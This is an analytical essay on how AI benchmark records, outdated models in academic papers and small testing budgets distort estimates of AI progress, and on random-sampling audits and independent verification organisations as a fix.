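People use the record of AI results to judge how fast AI is improving and what it can do now. If AI improves as fast on untested tasks as on tested ones, the missing results distort estimates of its current ability but not of its rate of improvement. If it improves more slowly on untested tasks, the record makes progress look too fast. Tests of old or badly equipped models make it look too slow.

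### Tasks that are easy to score are easier to train on

An index of AI progress combines scores from several benchmarks, and most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can score. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that AI companies can also train their models most easily on these tasks. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This works best when scoring is fast and accurate.

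Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training AI: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and it's easy to rank solutions from worse to better. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argues that verifiability is now the best predictor of what AI will do well, because it determines how much a model can practise.

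Wei also observes that nearly all popular benchmarks from the past ten years have the first four properties. If his law is right, the properties that get a task into an index also speed up progress on it, so the index overstates progress on other tasks. But his main evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. This can't show that AI improves more slowly on tasks that are hard to verify, because almost no popular benchmarks test those tasks.

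Some newer tests do cover work that is hard to score. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. METR also found that none of the evaluations AI models designed was useful. Both results are good evidence of a gap in 2026, but showing that it is growing would require running the same open-ended tests on at least two dates. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan to repeat theirs regularly.

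Figures from inside OpenAI fit the law less well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A program can test much of that code for speed and correct output, so ease of scoring can't be the only thing that makes a task easy for AI.

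Naam attributes part of the difference between benchmark-based time horizons and companies' own data to mechanical scoring, because it favours clearly defined tasks over messy ones. When he compares estimates for the same models, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios are 133 and 177 when the models differ, so comparing different models inflates them about fourfold. Impossible requests could account for some of the remaining difference, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are too high as estimates of the effect of scoring alone.

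Tasks that are hard to score now can also become easier to score. Wei points out that people can make a task easy to check by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Lean similarly made mathematical proofs easier to check. If Wei's law holds, AI should start to improve faster on a task once somebody builds a good scorer for it, so a forecast that assumes progress on today's open-ended tasks will always be slow would be too low.

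### An index made only of cheap tasks

A made-up example shows how large the error in a trend can be. Suppose half the tasks people care about are cheap to score and half are expensive, and an index covers only the cheap ones. The table gives the share of each kind that the best AI model can do.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap tasks (the index) | 40% | 80% | 90% |
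| Costly tasks | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| All tasks | 30% | 55% | 75% |

In the first year the index rises by 40 points and the true figure by 25, so the index overstates progress by 15 points. The general formula is

share of costly tasks × (rise on cheap tasks − rise on costly tasks)

which here is 0.5 × (40 − 10) = 15.

In the second year, costly tasks improve faster. The index rises by only 10 points because it is already near its maximum, while the true figure rises by 20. The same formula gives 0.5 × (10 − 30) = −10, so the index understates that year's progress by 10 points. Over both years, the index is off by only 5 points, but it shows a sharp slowdown that didn't happen.

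This reversal is likely whenever AI nearly solves a benchmark before it masters the work the benchmark is meant to represent. Flat scores on a nearly solved test, such as FrontierMath's Tier 4, are not evidence that AI has stopped improving.

METR's time horizon grows by doubling, so even a modest difference in pace between METR's tasks and work that is hard to score would compound, making the horizon on METR's tasks a poor guide to the horizon for that work. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that pace, the horizon on METR's tasks would be 64 times as long after two years. If the horizon for work that is hard to score doubled only once a year, it would be four times as long after the same period.

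Single-attempt scores are another measure that is easy to collect but can mislead in both directions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, arranged in families of four related questions. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. That is roughly the 89% expected of a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each of the four questions right.

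The single-attempt score can also understate improvement. If it rises from 96% to 98%, the model's chance of four successes in a row rises from 85% to 92%, a gain of seven points instead of two. This is one good reason to measure reliability separately from accuracy, which Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026).

### Old models in academic papers

Much of what people read about AI in medicine, law and teaching comes from academic papers, which often test models that are no longer the best. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far behind those models are. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, and found 112,303 papers about language models from January 2022 to the start of April 2026. They then used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping the 18,574 papers that tested a named language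 model on an applied task and reported a numerical result.

Gringras and Salahshoor rated the tested models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. A paper's gap is the rating of the best model available at the time of testing minus the rating of the best model tested. If GPT-5 was the best model available and the best one tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated 142, the gap was 8 points.

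Across the 12,668 papers with enough data, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are a major version and a product tier apart. About 17% of the papers tested the best model of the time. The gap was smallest in scientific reasoning, at 3.1 points, and largest in education, at 12.6. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in May 2024, was most often the top model a paper tested.

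The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. If the delay was really a year, the median gap falls to 3.8 points. The median was 3.5 points among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, but those papers may be more careful in other ways too, so the typical gap could be anywhere between 3.5 and 10.5 points. With no assumed delay, the median was 14.8 points, roughly the gap on the day a paper comes out.

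Model labels also added some uncertainty, because many papers name only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5. Matching the version to each paper's date instead lowered the median only slightly, to 9.0.

Readers often can't tell that a result is out of date. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts state a conclusion about AI in general instead of about the model tested. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts state whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. A doctor who reads that AI fails at some diagnosis may not know that the result concerns an old model with its reasoning switched off.

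The lag would be especially harmful if papers with negative conclusions about AI had used older models than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor tested for this and found no clear difference. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions, with a 95% range from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. The lag therefore doesn't seem to come from sceptics choosing weak models. The lag probably still makes the literature as a whole too pessimistic, because better models would have scored higher in both kinds of paper.

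*Frontier Lag* can't show which conclusions would change with newer models, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any paper's tests. Their search also missed an estimated 40% of the relevant papers in two large topic areas, although the missed papers seem to have used models at least as old as those in the papers they found. They didn't measure why researchers chose the models they did. Price and access are plausible reasons, but so is habit. Slow publication also adds to the lag that readers see.

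Someone who estimated the pace of AI progress from these papers would get a figure about 4 index points a year too low, because the models in the papers improve more slowly than the best models. This error matters most in fields such as education, where readers have few leaderboards to check the estimate against, whereas in coding they can look up a recent score within minutes.

### Small testing budgets

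A tester can also make a current model look weak by allowing it too little computing power, too few attempts or no tools. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified over 25 runs. They estimate that nine downgrades, including an older model, a worse scaffold and no tools, would lower the score to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps come from measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also involves a change of model version, so the example is better evidence that small handicaps compound than that the 9.9% figure is right. Nine handicaps that each cut a model's performance by 10% would leave it with 39% of its original performance.

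Gringras and Salahshoor also cite METR's finding that better elicitation changed the results on some agent tasks much more than a new model version did. They say the UK AI Security Institute similarly treats any one benchmark result as a snapshot that makes sense only alongside results for other models and set-ups.

The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate if each attempt has the same independent chance p of success. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

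1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model succeeds on 5% of attempts and its successor on 10%. A tester who allows one attempt sees a rise of 5 points, while one who allows ten sees the chance of at least one success rise from 40% to 65%, or 25 points. Both results are correct, but the first tester might dismiss a development that would alarm the second.

Making ten attempts at a task helps only if someone can recognise the successful one. Someone attacking a computer system usually can, because the attack either works or doesn't, while a manager with ten business plans may not know which is best. A larger budget for attempts therefore raises scores most on tasks that are easy to check, which widens the gap in scores between those tasks and the rest.

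Larger budgets don't always make AI look better in comparisons with people, as the 32-hour results on RE-Bench showed. They can also make progress look too fast if they rise as models improve. Gundlach and colleagues found that the top-scoring models have cost more to run each year. Part of the rise in top scores therefore reflects higher spending. To measure how much comes from better models, testers need to run old and new models at the same budget, or publish scores at several budgets as ARC Prize does.

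Forecasters can still underestimate progress when they have good, recent data. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, up from about five. By early March METR had estimated one new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. She had used up-to-date measurements and allowed for some acceleration, so better coverage would not have prevented the mistake, which came from a change in the pace of progress.

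### Blank cells and lower bounds

Nobody tests every model on every benchmark, so any table of results has blank cells. The easiest correction is to leave them visibly blank. Suppose two equally capable models would each score 90% on a cheap test and 30% on an expensive one. Testers run both tests on the older model but only the cheap test on the newer one. An index that averages the available scores gives the older model 60% and the newer one 90%, showing 30 points of progress that didn't happen. Counting the blank as zero gives the newer model 45%, which shows a false decline of 15 points.

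An index can avoid this by comparing two models only on tests that both have taken. It should also list the tests it left out, with the reason for each omission, whether price, access or lack of interest. A missing score is more suspicious when a developer refused access than when nobody had $9,300 for a run of PaperBench.

For academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist with three core items: the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that these three would take about 500 characters, so reporting them would require almost no effort. The checklist would help readers see when a paper tested an old model, but it wouldn't help researchers test newer ones. For that, they suggest that funders pay for access to current models.

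For claims that a model *can* do something, readers can also treat the best score anyone has obtained as a lower bound, since a better scaffold or a larger budget may raise the score later. This approach requires a sound test, and even then luck can push a score above the model's real ability. On a test with 500 tasks, the best of ten runs at around 80% would typically beat the average run by up to 2.8 points. The best score also isn't a lower bound on reliability or on what an ordinary customer will get.

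The difference between two lower bounds on AI capability can overstate or understate how fast AI is improving. Suppose last year's best model could do 50% of a set of tasks but testers got it to do only 40%, while this year's best model can do 60% and testers get it to do 58%. The measured rise is 18 points, but the true rise is only 10, because the testers also got better at drawing out what the models can do.

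### Choosing claims by lot

None of these corrections leads to more checks of claims that are expensive to verify. If testers chose claims to check at random, with known probabilities, readers could reweight the results to estimate what share of all claims are true, without guessing at the testers' motives. The probabilities needn't be equal. A programme could give claims about dangerous abilities a 50% chance of being checked and routine benchmark scores a 1% chance, as long as it recorded those probabilities.

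With a fixed budget, the number of checks in each group should be proportional to

N × S / √c

where N is the number of claims in the group, c is the price of a check, and S is the spread of the answers. For true-or-false claims with truth rate t, the spread is √(t(1 − t)), which is largest when half of them are true. Survey statisticians call this optimal allocation.

The rule comes from comparing how much spending one more dollar in each group would reduce the variance of the overall estimate. If testers have made n checks in a group, that group adds an amount proportional to (N × S)²/n to the variance. One more check costs c and reduces that amount by about (N × S)²/n². The budget lowers the variance most when the reduction per dollar, (N × S)²/(n² × c), is the same in every group, since otherwise moving money from one group to another would lower it further. Solving for n gives the rule.

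The table applies it to the 200 claims from the earlier example, assuming a cheap check costs $100 and a costly one costs $10,000.

| | Claims (N) | Truth rate | Spread (S) | Price (c) | N × S / √c | Checks | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 100 | 80% | 0.4 | $100 | 4 | 40 | $4,000 |
| Costly | 100 | 50% | 0.5 | $10,000 | 0.5 | 5 | $50,000 |

The ratio is eight cheap checks to one costly check, so $54,000 buys 40 cheap checks and five costly ones. A costly check is a hundred times the price of a cheap one but only eight times as rare, so the costly claims take 93% of the money. Testers don't know the truth rates in advance, but this matters little. If they assumed a spread of 0.5 in both groups, the same budget would buy about 49 cheap checks and nearly five costly ones.

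With only five costly claims checked, the estimate of the overall truth rate is typically off by 11 points and has a 95% margin of error of about 22. A tester who spent $10,000 checking every cheap claim and ignored the costly ones would report 80% instead of 65%, an error of 15 points. For a single round, adding the costly checks therefore reduces the error only from 15 points to a typical 11, and it costs more than five times as much.

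The advantage grows with repetition, because averaging tends to reduce random error but not bias. After four rounds on new sets of similar claims, the typical error of the average would be under 6 points, while the record of cheap claims would still be 15 points too high. A single round of 100 cheap checks and 20 costly ones could reach a margin of 10 points for $210,000.

Each of the five costly checks represents a tenth of all 200 claims, so if a developer denied access for one of them, the range of possible truth rates would widen by 10 percentage points. The programme would have to report that claim as unresolved, because replacing it with one that is easier to check would bring back the bias that the draw was meant to remove. The draw also can't include results that companies never published.

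The share of claims that are true doesn't measure AI progress, because companies might make bolder claims every year and be right equally often. To estimate progress, testers would apply the same rule to tasks instead of claims. They would draw some tasks that are cheap to score and a few that need expert graders, then give the same tasks to each year's leading models at the same budget. Reusing the tasks makes the trend more precise, because differences in difficulty between task sets can't be mistaken for progress. The testers would have to keep the tasks secret, because leaks would also create the appearance of progress.

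### Who could run the checks

The most developed proposals concern independent verification organisations, licensed bodies of experts that would assess whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the American laws that provide for them. California created a system for designating such organisations in September 2026, but developers don't have to use one. Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit of their catastrophic risk assessments. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

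These schemes mostly concern catastrophic risk, and as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, none involves choosing ordinary capability claims at random. Kalkar and colleagues also want verification to cover AI products in everyday use, and want lawmakers to set criteria for which products need it, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be. This is a sensible way to prevent harm, but it would bias the public record towards high-stakes claims unless the organisations also reserved part of their budget for checking claims chosen at random.

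Keeping auditors independent is the most serious difficulty. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AI companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. A lottery would stop companies from choosing what is assessed, and a common fund could ensure that no company pays its own auditor. But auditors would still depend on companies for access and face the pressure that METR's investigators described.

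Kalkar and colleagues also want verifiers to issue their findings, favourable or not. A binding duty to publish is essential for random checks. Suppose auditors check ten randomly chosen claims that are costly to verify and find five true and five false, but two of the false results never appear. Readers would see five true claims out of eight, or 63%, and the random selection would no longer protect them from a biased sample. Publicly registering the chosen claims before testing would at least reveal that two results were missing.

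Cost is a smaller obstacle than it first appears if a costly check is $10,000. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, so the $210,000 for the larger round would cover about nine days at that rate. A costly check could be far more expensive than $10,000, since METR's investigation at OpenAI used 40 times that amount in computing alone. If the average were $100,000, the 20 costly checks would total $2 million, which would be hard for a university group to raise but is a small sum for the industry.

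Better tools might lower the cost of verification. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor calls for public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. He established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company. Shared software would save every auditor from building the same set-up, though a programme would still have to keep its current test questions private.

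Slow verification is harder to fix. Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the verifier assessed, and that a new version needs a new review. They also cite reports that developers give outside evaluators very little time. Even if a careful verdict comes too late for customers, it would still help to estimate how often a company's claims hold up, and that rate changes more slowly than its models do. A programme that checks randomly chosen claims can therefore take three months over a check.

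Researchers could run a pilot before any licensing law passes. They could list the capability claims in six months of company announcements and system cards, sort them by the estimated price of a check, and sample 40 that are cheap to check and five that are costly. They might be unable to check some of the five at any price they could afford, but the list would still give them the number of costly claims companies make, which is the denominator for any estimate of coverage.
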